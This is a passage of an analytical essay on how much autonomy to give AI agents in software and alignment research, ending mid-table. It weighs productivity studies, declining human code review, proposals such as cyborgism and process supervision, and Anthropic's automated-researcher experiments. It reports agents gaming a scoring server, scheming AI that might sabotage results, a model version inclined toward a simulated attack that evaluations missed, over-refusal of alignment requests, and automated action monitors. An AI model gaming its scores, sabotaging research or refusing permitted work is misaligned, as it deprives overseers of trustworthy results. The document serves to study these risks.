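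They also checked whether developers had gamed the target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. But spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

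The study compares AI use with less or no AI use, so it doesn't measure how output changes with supervision. It does show why Anthropic's 25% would be hard to interpret without more detail. Developers who adopted AI early had already been nearly two standard deviations more productive than their colleagues. A similar difference between auto mode's early users and other users could easily produce a gap of 25%.

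By contrast, METR's earlier randomized trial, from 2025, found that experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI than without it. The trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to current agents. The age of the code may also explain part of the result. METR's developers worked on mature projects, and at He and colleagues' company, AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

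Participants in a trial of this kind have to do some of their work without AI. If they leave out the jobs they would hate to do by hand, the trial misses the work where AI helps most. An experiment on autonomy limits would face the same problem, because participants might leave out any job they didn't want to supervise step by step. Leaving those jobs out would also be evidence about how long a team could keep its limits.

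Researchers disagree about why the gains grow over time. He and colleagues find that output rises as developers gain experience with AI, but they can't separate the effect of experience from that of better models. Demirer and colleagues mostly credit the models, because the early Claude Code users improved when a new model arrived rather than steadily with practice. If they are right, a team that keeps its limits for a year could loosen them later and catch up quickly. If practice matters more, the team would also fall behind in skill.

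### The review bottleneck

Suppose a team's members can spend a total of 40 hours a week overseeing its agents. If a person must approve each action, every job takes an hour of answering approval requests and another hour of reviewing the result, so the team finishes 20 jobs a week. Without those approvals, the agents could draft 100 jobs a week, but a person would still have to review each one.

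| How the team works | Human time per job | Jobs drafted | Jobs reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each action, then reviews | 2 hours | 20 | 20 |
| Only reviews, as fast as before | 1 hour | 100 | 40 |
| Only reviews, but more slowly because nobody followed the work | 1.5 hours | 100 | 27 |
| Skims | 24 minutes | 100 | 100 |

The output ratio is 5 in each of the last three rows if we count jobs drafted, but if we count only properly reviewed jobs, it is at most 2, and falls to 1.33 if reviewers need longer. When human time is the constraint, the ratio is the human time per job with supervision divided by the human time per job without it, so the agent's speed doesn't affect it. If reviewing an unsupervised job took more than two hours, the team would finish less work than it did with supervision.

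The last row is tempting because the team can report 100 finished jobs. The company that He and colleagues studied moved partway in that direction. Its pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, and the share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human reviewer. By April 2026, there were 310 for every earlier 100, and about 99 of the 310 had no human reviewer.

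People also reviewed less thoroughly. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84% of pull requests, and late in the period the company began to accept some pull requests on an AI's approval alone. The researchers count these changes as part of the effect of adopting AI. The 1.46 figure therefore comes from a company that also gave up much of its human review, and a company that kept that review might have gained less.

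It is uncertain whether the company replaced human review with something equally good. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, and neither did the rate of follow-up bug fixes. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But these measures miss faults that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects and finds a similar but less clear pattern. A person other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI. For those with such signs, the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a few prolific people account for most of it. Among contributors labelled "fleet operators", the rate fell below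 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before any detectable use of AI.

### Research that runs but finds little

Software has tests that can catch some of what a reviewer misses, but research often doesn't. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, where they gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other about detecting when the data given to a model for tables has changed in character.

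The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to computing hardware. Each had to produce a paper worthy of a top conference. The original authors graded the papers from 1 to 6, giving the persona paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did a great deal of work. They surveyed the literature, fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. People repaired a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but the agents did all the engineering themselves. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

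The agents failed at choosing a direction. The persona agent planned to explore three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It got some positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. Kirgis and colleagues required agents to wait at least 48 hours before writing, but they let a second AI agent waive this requirement. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

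AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance over about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to rethink their data or methods.

Kirgis and colleagues did not run the same projects with a person steering the agents, so the experiment can't show how output would have compared. Having a person approve each command would probably have helped little, because the commands worked. A researcher who looked at the plan after five hours might have sent the agent back to the methods it had skipped. For this kind of work, having a person direct the agent could take much less time than having them approve every action, and could prevent more wasted effort.

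The evidence is narrow, covering only two questions. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own views on how to answer the questions. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the failures are less likely to be due to a fault in one model. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5, and those may do better.

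People also still contribute a lot to long tasks at OpenAI. Over half of its agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved human intervention. If all of those tasks would otherwise have failed, agents working without help would have completed fewer than half as many. The actual drop could be smaller, because some interventions may only have saved time. OpenAI's figure also covers help with the work rather than permission to act, and a team could drop approval prompts while keeping someone available to help.

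### What supervision catches and costs

An agent can use the wrong method and still produce an answer that looks right. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those across the group.

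The agent's final numbers fell within the accepted range, so it would have passed a check of the output alone. When the laboratory's staff reviewed the steps, they found it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, but with other flies the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

The staff don't watch their agents continuously, and they caught this by examining the agent's work after it had finished. The case therefore supports careful auditing more than per-action approval, since a person approving commands one at a time could easily have missed that the calculation left out the other flies.

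Auditing takes time, though Passi and Singh don't measure how much. They cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log came to 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour just to read it. A log from a run of several days could take longer to check than the analysis would have taken by hand.

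Some checks are quick for people who know the subject. In another task, the agent had to work out when a walking fly's legs were on the ground. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite phase. If they don't, he can see at a glance that something went wrong earlier in the analysis. But a labelling error of one video frame, which can arise because some programming languages count from zero and others from one, would not show up in the plot.

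For a research team, the output ratio depends heavily on whether it has quick checks for the errors that matter. Such checks could let agents work alone for a long time while people still catch most of their mistakes. A team that lacks them must either use the time it saved to audit the agents' work or accept unverified results.

### How the visible gap can still decide

Commits, pull requests, experiments and benchmark scores are easy to count, and managers can see them the same week. It takes much longer to find out whether customers use a product or whether a finding holds up. Kirgis and colleagues point out that most tests of AI research measure how well agents improve a fixed score that a program can check, and leave out choosing a hypothesis or recognising that an approach has failed.

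The company met the officer's target of doubling its merged pull requests, a visible measure, but the count didn't show that people had stopped reviewing nearly a third of them. A rival that heard only about the doubling might loosen its own limits to keep up, without knowing what the company had given up or whether its customers had noticed any benefit.

In the two-firm example, with a market worth 100, the ratio of 1.41 for pull requests would justify dropping a limit if the expected cost of incidents were below 8.5, while the ratio of 1.10 for projects would justify it only below 2.4. A firm with an expected cost of 5 would therefore drop the limit if it went by pull requests and keep it if it went by projects. If customers respond to products and not to pull requests, dropping the limit would lose the firm money. Competition might eventually correct the mistake, but only if the firm could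 trace its losses to the missing limit.

The visible measures can also leave out benefits. Zhou usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks on them when he needs to. The time he saves by not approving commands is valuable even if he ships no extra code. A developer with that experience has good reason to resist a return to manual approval, whatever the output ratio.

Some users weigh the time saved against the possible damage. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on production systems. Zhou returns to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf. Both work at companies that use auto mode as their default, so the looser default did not stop them from approving actions manually where they thought a mistake would be serious.

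## The argument over limiting alignment research assistants

Some alignment researchers have proposed assistants with built-in limits, so that safety would depend less on a tired person reading prompts. Others answer that such assistants could be too slow to help.

### Three ways to limit an assistant

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new method can detect when a language model is lying. An unrestricted agent would read the literature, choose and run the experiments, and write up its conclusion.

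In 2023, a group of alignment researchers proposed cyborgism, which would leave every choice in that project to a person. The AI is a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text, not to follow instructions. The researcher works with it through a program called Loom, which displays several continuations of a passage as branches of a tree. They might generate twenty ways the lie detector could fail, cut the weak ones and extend the rest.

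The proposal addresses two risks. The first is that if an agent does part of the thinking, its preferences can affect which ideas are kept, and nobody can reliably identify those preferences by examining its neural network. The second is that a language model becomes a better research agent by getting better at staying on task and pursuing goals, and a dangerous agent would need the same skills. An alignment team that improves its own agents could therefore hasten the danger it is trying to prevent.

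The evidence that cyborgism works is mostly anecdotal. One of its most experienced practitioners reported that GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, had not directly helped much with alignment research, though it had taught them a lot about language models. The group expected pressure on the limit, because people would always be tempted to record how humans steer the model and then automate the steering. One participant in the online discussion of the proposal agreed that full agents would eventually outcompete human-steered systems, but thought it was still unclear how much human steering could achieve.

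*The spectrum* (2022), from the non-profit research lab Ought, proposes a limit on how people train and judge an assistant. Developers usually supervise outcomes by adjusting the whole system to raise a final score. Ought would instead supervise the process, splitting the lie-detector project into small steps such as finding relevant studies, checking whether each one applies and designing a test. People would then judge whether each step was sound.

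Ought mainly worries that a capable system will learn to game its score. A system rewarded for a high detection rate might exploit a quirk in the test data, and a much more powerful one might tamper with the measurement. Ought's other concern is that nobody may know for years whether a piece of alignment research was right, so there are few outcomes to train on.

*Thoughts on process based supervision*, a forum post, notes that Holden Karnofsky, who had earlier proposed tool AI, also took up process-based supervision and credited it mainly to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A newer name for it is MONA, or "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The AI learns to do well only on its next step, while the person judging that step can consider its long-term consequences. Unlike an approval prompt, this kind of limit could let an assistant work alone for a week, as long as people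 understood and trusted the kinds of step it took.

In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a third design, called Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own and take no actions. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. It could estimate how likely the lie detector is to work, but a person would have to run the experiments.

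Bengio worries that agents trained to imitate or please people may come to deceive them or to protect themselves. He also suggests using Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates whether another agent's planned action would cause harm. In that role it would supervise unrestricted agents instead of competing with them. The cyborgism group had doubts about systems of this general kind, arguing that an AI needs many of an agent's skills to answer hard questions well, so building such an AI would make it easier to build an agent.

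### Whether limited assistants would finish in time

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that making very advanced AI safe may take a huge amount of work and that there may be little time to do it. AI can speed up the research that makes AI more capable, and each better model can speed it up further. Carlsmith says it would be a "recipe for disaster" for this research to accelerate while safety work still has to wait for people, who are slow and scarce.

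He wants to build an "alignment MVP" (from "minimum viable product"), an AI that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building a safe superintelligence, so if people could build a safe superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP and then have its help with the remaining work.

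Carlsmith objects to work that has to wait for people, but he does not reject limited assistants in general. He thinks some alignment research may need only AIs that have short-term goals or are not agents. People could also evaluate an automated project as it runs and step in only when they find a problem. They would no longer approve each action, but they would still supervise the project.

A hypothetical alignment team needs five years to finish its work unaided. Capability research at its old pace would produce a dangerous system in six years, so the team would finish with a year to spare unless capability research sped up.

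| Speed of capability research | Time until the dangerous system | Speed-up the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 6 years | None |
| 1.9 times the old pace | 3.2 years | 1.6 times |
| 3.8 times the old pace | 1.6 years | 3.2 times |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

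In this example, a limited assistant can be slower than an unrestricted one as long as it is fast enough. Doubling the team's speed would be enough in the second row but not in the third. Halving the speed of capability research would help the team as much as doubling its own speed. Carlsmith also thinks restraint on capabilities would remain extremely important even if alignment research were automated.

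Nobody knows the deadline or the amount of work. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A team that had based its limits on that forecast would now have reason to reconsider them.

Speed also helps only if people can tell good research from bad. Carlsmith expects this to be easiest where results can be measured with a number, harder in ordinary science, and hardest in conceptual work, which people can judge only by thinking the argument through. It is harder still if the AI might be scheming, because it could sabotage its results or hold back good ideas, and scientific review has rarely had to deal with a contributor who wanted the whole project to fail.

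### The case that the limits will fail

People who expect alignment teams to give up their limits are relying on four premises:

1. Less restricted agents produce more alignment research.
2. The people in charge can see the difference.
3. They respond to it by loosening the limits.
4. Nothing else offsets that pressure.

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, gives a good reason to doubt the premise about output. He argues that alignment research is mainly short of precise questions and good judgement about what to study. For example, researchers need to define "deceptive alignment" precisely enough that a test for it would measure the right thing. In March 2026 he expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months. He expected it to help by a factor of about two in turning vague concerns into precise questions, with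 no sudden improvement within 18 months.

If running experiments takes 40% of a project's time, an agent that ran them instantly would make the whole project only about 1.7 times as fast. Africa admits that there is little quantitative evidence on how well AI formulates questions. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar pattern, with Claude able to match or outperform skilled people at a well-specified experiment, though it remains much weaker at choosing goals.

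METR's findings also support keeping people in charge. Human researchers still control the research process at Anthropic, and much of the acceleration comes from their use of AI as an assistant. A limit that lets people choose the direction of research may therefore slow it only a little at present.

Some limits might even improve the work. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* compared two ways of training a model that scores solutions to maths problems. The version trained on feedback about each step was much more reliable than the one trained on final answers. But OpenAI did not know whether this would hold outside maths, where it is often harder to judge whether a single step is correct. Ought itself concedes that outcome-based training can almost always do better on any one metric.

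The reply to Africa is that running many experiments can partly make up for poor judgement. He reports that Anthropic likes to run ten experiments on weak models instead of one expensive experiment on a strong model, which he compares to brute force. A team that approved every step would struggle to work that way. METR also sees signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. The premise is therefore fairly strong for research that consists of many quick tests, but weak for research that depends on finding the right question.

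Managers may not be able to see the gap, because they mostly see activity. In informal Slack polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This figure and the 1.9 figure can both be right, since people who work faster may still have to wait for computing power or for other people.

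In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of a staff survey. It objected to the sample size and wording, among other things, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

Even so, a research director who hears "12 times" may loosen a limit that a better estimate would have justified keeping.

Outsiders see less of the evidence than METR did, because Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of what METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could also give others a roadmap for going faster. Rivals therefore know that Anthropic has sped up but not exactly how, so they can't tell whether looser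 limits on agents contributed much.

Even a visible gap needn't change a decision. Many people join alignment teams because they worry about unsafe AI, and they may accept lower output for work they can trust. But if they think the deadline is close, the same worry may make them feel obliged to loosen their limits, even with no customer or profit involved. Some may loosen them without good evidence that it helps. Ought observed in 2022 that DeepMind and OpenAI tended to favour outcome-based methods even where those worked worse, and attributed this to research taste and the tools they already had.

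Some developments could offset the competitive pressure. Ought expects that trouble with early advanced AI would make people see the advantages of supervising the process, at least for the most important uses, provided someone has developed the methods by then. Ought also imagines a process-based system that protects its own design by having one component reject any change that would make another component's role unclear. But it accepts that this would work only within a single system, so another team could still build an outcome-based one.

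After an accident, a company might restrict all its agents, including alignment assistants. Or it might demand more safety research immediately, and loosening the limits on those assistants might be the quickest way to get it. The fourth premise is the hardest to judge because it depends on what companies and governments decide to do.

### When rivals share the results

In the two-firm example, a firm that dropped its limit gained revenue that its rival lost. Alignment research differs because published results help everyone. Suppose two companies' alignment teams each produce 10 useful results a year with limits and 20 without, and both publish everything. If one team drops its limits, both companies can use 30 results a year instead of 20. The restricted team loses nothing, and it may have less reason to loosen its own limits because the other team has done some of the research it needed.

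Economists call something like this a public good, because one person's use of it leaves just as much for others and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. That weakens the commercial motive for loosening limits, but also the motive for paying for the research. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety work. Anthropic cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure, since safety research can take a lot of time without needing much computing power.

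Mistakes spread in the same way. If one in ten of the unrestricted team's results contained a hidden flaw, two flawed results a year could enter both companies' methods. The restricted team could check its own work carefully and still rely on a faulty lie detector from the other company. To prevent this, it would have to check other people's results too, which would leave less time for its own research.

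The public-good argument has limits. Methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it a better product, so a company may want them before its competitors have them. Researchers compete for credit, jobs and grants even when their employers don't compete over the results. Companies also withhold some findings, as Anthropic did with its redactions, although those concerned the speed of AI development rather than alignment methods.

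### Keeping up with colleagues

An alignment team inside an AI company also has to keep pace with the people who make the models more capable. In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives some idea of how those people work. One of its measures, the R&D Automation Index, estimates how much of Anthropic's AI research and development Claude performs.

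The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises.

Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

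If an alignment team had decided in February never to let its assistants work above AL3, and its work resembled the rest of the company's, the rule would have affected less than 1% of its work at first and about a quarter by August. The team would have noticed the restriction much more as colleagues on other teams handed over whole tasks.

The index doesn't show how much having Claude lead that work increased the company's output. It also doesn't separate alignment research from other research, so it can't show whether Anthropic's safety teams use Claude more or less freely than their colleagues do.

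Anthropic's figures also suggest why an alignment team might replace approval prompts. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions. Having people check a billion decisions that month, at five seconds each, would have taken nearly 8,700 full-time staff. Instead, an automatic monitor checks every action before it happens and blocks about one in 47,000. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them.

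Those numbers don't measure how well the replacement works. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely try anything harmful or that the monitor misses a lot. The monitor may also be less useful for alignment research than for security, because a badly designed experiment can consist entirely of permitted actions.

Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, notes that the figures came out days after several AI executives had called for slower development. Anthropic wrote that it would expect its numbers to shift if companies coordinated on the pace of development, which hints that the current figures depend partly on what rivals do. But the statement also covers computing power and the oversight of agents, and it does not specify which numbers would change or by how much.

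### When one team is enough

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe another pressure, which they call the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several well-meaning groups can each take a step that affects all of them, and each must judge whether the step would do more good than harm. The most optimistic group acts first, so if the step is harmful, the group that takes it has probably overestimated its benefits.

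Suppose that releasing a powerful research agent would do more harm than good, and that each alignment team has a 10% chance of mistakenly thinking otherwise. If the teams judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 41% with five teams and 88% with twenty. In practice, the teams read the same papers and talk to each other, so their mistakes would probably overlap and the risk would grow more slowly as teams are added.

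The teams in this example aren't trying to beat each other, so ending commercial competition would not solve the problem. The cyborgism group worried about the same problem in their own field. They thought tools for speeding up alignment research would probably also speed up capability research, and that someone might release them despite a consensus that doing so was harmful. They suggested keeping the more powerful tools private and being ready to abandon the project.

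The curse applies less neatly to a team that loosens the limits on its own agents. If a mistake damages only that team's files, other teams can carry on. The curse applies more strongly if the agents can reach outside systems, or if other teams adopt flawed results without checking them.

Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that a group in this position give weight to the fact that others have held back. An alignment team could ask several others to review its plan before it drops a limit. This would help most if the reviewers formed their opinions independently, but it would sometimes delay a safe change.

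### Company teams, nonprofits and government institutes

A company's safety team probably feels the pressure to keep pace most strongly. It can see how much its colleagues' agents produce, and it may have to finish its checks before a release date that other people set. Unlike outsiders, though, it may be able to use the unreleased models behind the acceleration that METR described. It can also ask the company's leaders to slow capability work, which would ease the pressure without loosening any autonomy limits.

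An independent nonprofit has no product to release and can make careful work part of its purpose, but it has to persuade funders, who may compare it with groups that produce more papers. If it uses only public models, it could fall behind a company's team even with no limits on its agents, so loosening those limits would close only part of the gap. A nonprofit can also choose work where independence matters more than speed. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic, and a company's own researchers could not have provided the same outside judgement, however fast their agents were.

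A government institute doesn't need customers, and its security rules may restrict agents even if its researchers object. It may still be under pressure to show ministers that it can keep up with the companies it studies. It also depends on those companies for its tools. Africa cites internal evidence from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, that Claude refuses too many requests related to alignment research. In that case the developer has imposed a limit that the institute did not choose and may not be able to remove.

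Public funding can also affect the limits other teams set on their agents. Africa recommends that funders stop paying mainly for people to carry out well-specified experiments, and instead support researchers who are good at choosing and defining problems. A funder that followed this advice would have less reason to judge a team by the number of experiments its agents run. It could also pay for independent checks of results, which would help a slower team show that its work was more reliable.

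## Experiments with AI agents doing alignment research

The case for loosening the limits on alignment research assistants depends on whether less restricted agents produce more good research. In April and August 2026, Anthropic published experiments in which agents worked on alignment problems with little human involvement. The agents outscored human researchers both times. Neither experiment was designed to compare them with the same agents under tighter limits, but both reports include side experiments that come close to that comparison.

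### A weak teacher and a strong student

The April experiment was about weak-to-strong supervision, training a strong AI model using only a weaker model's judgements. Researchers study it as a stand-in for a problem people may later have to face, supervising systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The main task was to pick the better of two chat replies.

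They scored each training method by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the student achieves when it learns from correct answers instead of the teacher's. Suppose the teacher picks the better reply 60% of the time and the student could reach 80%. If the student reaches 65% after learning from the teacher, it has recovered 5 of the 20 points, for a PGR of 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct answers.

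Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked a combined 800 hours over five more days and reached 0.97. In the example, the researchers' student would be right 64.6% of the time and the agents' student 79.4%. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents cost about $18,000, including computing.

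The agents had the advantages of starting with the researchers' code for the earlier methods and working far more hours. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers in its August study, those hours would cost $16,800, so the agents got much better results for what may have been about the same cost.

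The 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated, because agents could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set more like practice data. A method that reaches the top after hundreds of attempts may score well partly because it fits quirks of that one test.

### What the agents were free to decide

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with access to a forum for sharing findings with the others and a place to store code. It could propose a hypothesis, run a small test, train a model or drop an idea at any point without asking anyone. The researchers had already chosen the problem, the data, the two models and how to score the results. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools for examining a model's internals or giving some training examples more weight.

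Those starting points helped a great deal. Nine agents without them soon converged on similar ideas and finished with a score a little under 0.7, almost three times the human score. This compares only two teams, but it suggests that a few minutes of human direction can improve results as much as days of agent time.

The agents did worse when they were given more detailed instructions. During development, Wen and colleagues tried a workflow in which agents had to propose ideas, write a plan, write the code, run a quick test, train the model fully and analyse the results, in that order. These agents did worse than agents with no workflow. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, the fixed order took the agent through planning and into full training, whereas agents without a workflow tended to run a small test of the assumption first. Results were also much worse when Claude wrote a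 long list of specific ideas in advance for the agents to carry out, because many of the ideas failed and the agents had already committed to them.

Anthropic writes that too much structure hurt the agents' progress "badly" in the April experiment. This is the experiment's most directly relevant finding on autonomy limits, but there is little evidence for it. Wen and colleagues more cautiously describe a consistent pattern in development logs that they had "not validated at full scale", and they give no scores for it.

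A fixed workflow also differs from the limits alignment teams have reason to want. Nobody checked the agents' work between steps, so the workflow made them less flexible without making them safer. A person who approved each plan could let the agent run a small test first. But a team that approves one detailed plan at the start and holds the agent to it might have the same problem.

### High scores that didn't carry over

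The agents repeatedly tried to game the score. Some found patterns in the data that let them skip the weak teacher, and some used the scoring server's replies to work out answers they weren't supposed to have. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but none of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

Wen and colleagues also looked at capping the number of submissions, but this stopped the gaming only when the cap was around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. With any practical cap, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. For this problem, limiting how often agents could act was a poor substitute for a test they couldn't game.

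The researchers tested two of the agents' methods on other kinds of data to see whether they generalised. The best one scored 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking computer code, about twice the code score of the best human-tuned method. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the student model worse on code.

A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic commercial model, produced a half-point improvement, which could be due to chance. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* presents this as the main limitation and, like Anthropic's own summary, says the trial used the agents' best method. But the technical report gives that method a PGR of 0.78, so the top-scoring method may never have been tried on a production model. Wen and colleagues suspect that the signal they got from Sonnet 4 was too weak and that a richer way of asking for its preferences might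 have worked. They also acknowledge that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data they were developed on.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covered a wider set of problems, ten kinds of bad behaviour that other researchers had already built tests for. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs), revealing private information and falling for prompt injection. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to find ways to train it out of a small open model. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

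The agents tried to raise a score based on three to five public tests. The score for each test is the percentage of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that the new method closes. The researchers combined these scores using the geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closes 80%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three tests scores 32%, although the ordinary average is 43%. A method that makes no progress on one test scores zero overall.

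These agents had less freedom than the April ones. Before training, each had to write a short paper describing its method, and a monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a more capable model's behaviour. A model therefore approved each experiment in place of a person, much as in Claude Code's auto mode. Chen and colleagues didn't run the same problems without the monitor to measure how much it slowed the agents.

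Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on another test the agents had never seen. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations meant to provoke the bad behaviour and a judge model rates the result. The trained models did better on almost every failure.

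The methods had side effects that the study's checks could miss. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions. An appendix to the version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, shows that instruction-following got worse in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check typically rejected a method only if the drop exceeded about 11 to 13 points. The later version's title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which fits the evidence better.

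Petri also measures safety imperfectly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a version of one model that was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations had not detected this version's severe misalignment. A method can therefore do well in automated audits and still leave a model dangerous.

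In a more realistic trial from the same study, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the agent had closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is more encouraging than the failed transfer in April, but the agent was working towards the Petri audit itself, while Anthropic's normal training has to cover far more than ten failures.

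### Agents' ideas and researchers' ideas

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea, and Chen's team then implemented the ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours of work on average.

Because the researchers could not run or revise their ideas, Anthropic treats the result "less as a direct comparison" and more as evidence for a workflow in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the ability checks. The scoring rule gives zero for failing to improve on a single test, so a sound idea with one badly chosen setting can score zero. An hour of trial and error might have fixed some of the ideas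 that scored zero.

The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods each had a random measurement error of around 3 points, the luckiest would score about 8 points too high. The size of the agents' advantage also depends on which methods are compared. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the human ideas averaged 20%. But Anthropic says Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

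In another part of the study, 30 runs started from a human idea and 30 let the agents choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This shows little about supervision, since nobody oversaw the agents in either group and they could abandon the human idea once they had given it a fair try. The result conflicts with the April result, where different starting points helped. One possible reason is that the August agents all began by surveying published methods, which may have given them enough direction. The August evidence is also stronger. On one failure, Chen and colleagues ran seven teams with five different human ideas each and seven with none. The human ideas made the methods more varied at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts.

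### What restrictions cost the August agents

Two of the study's side results allow a rough estimate of the output ratio for particular limits. For the first, Chen and colleagues restricted the training methods that agents could use to reduce sycophancy.

| What the agents could use | Gap closed | Output ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Any method the study's general rules allowed | 26.4% | 1 |
| Imitating example answers, plus learning from a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% | 1.4 |
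| Imitating example answers from public data only | 6.0% | 4.4 |
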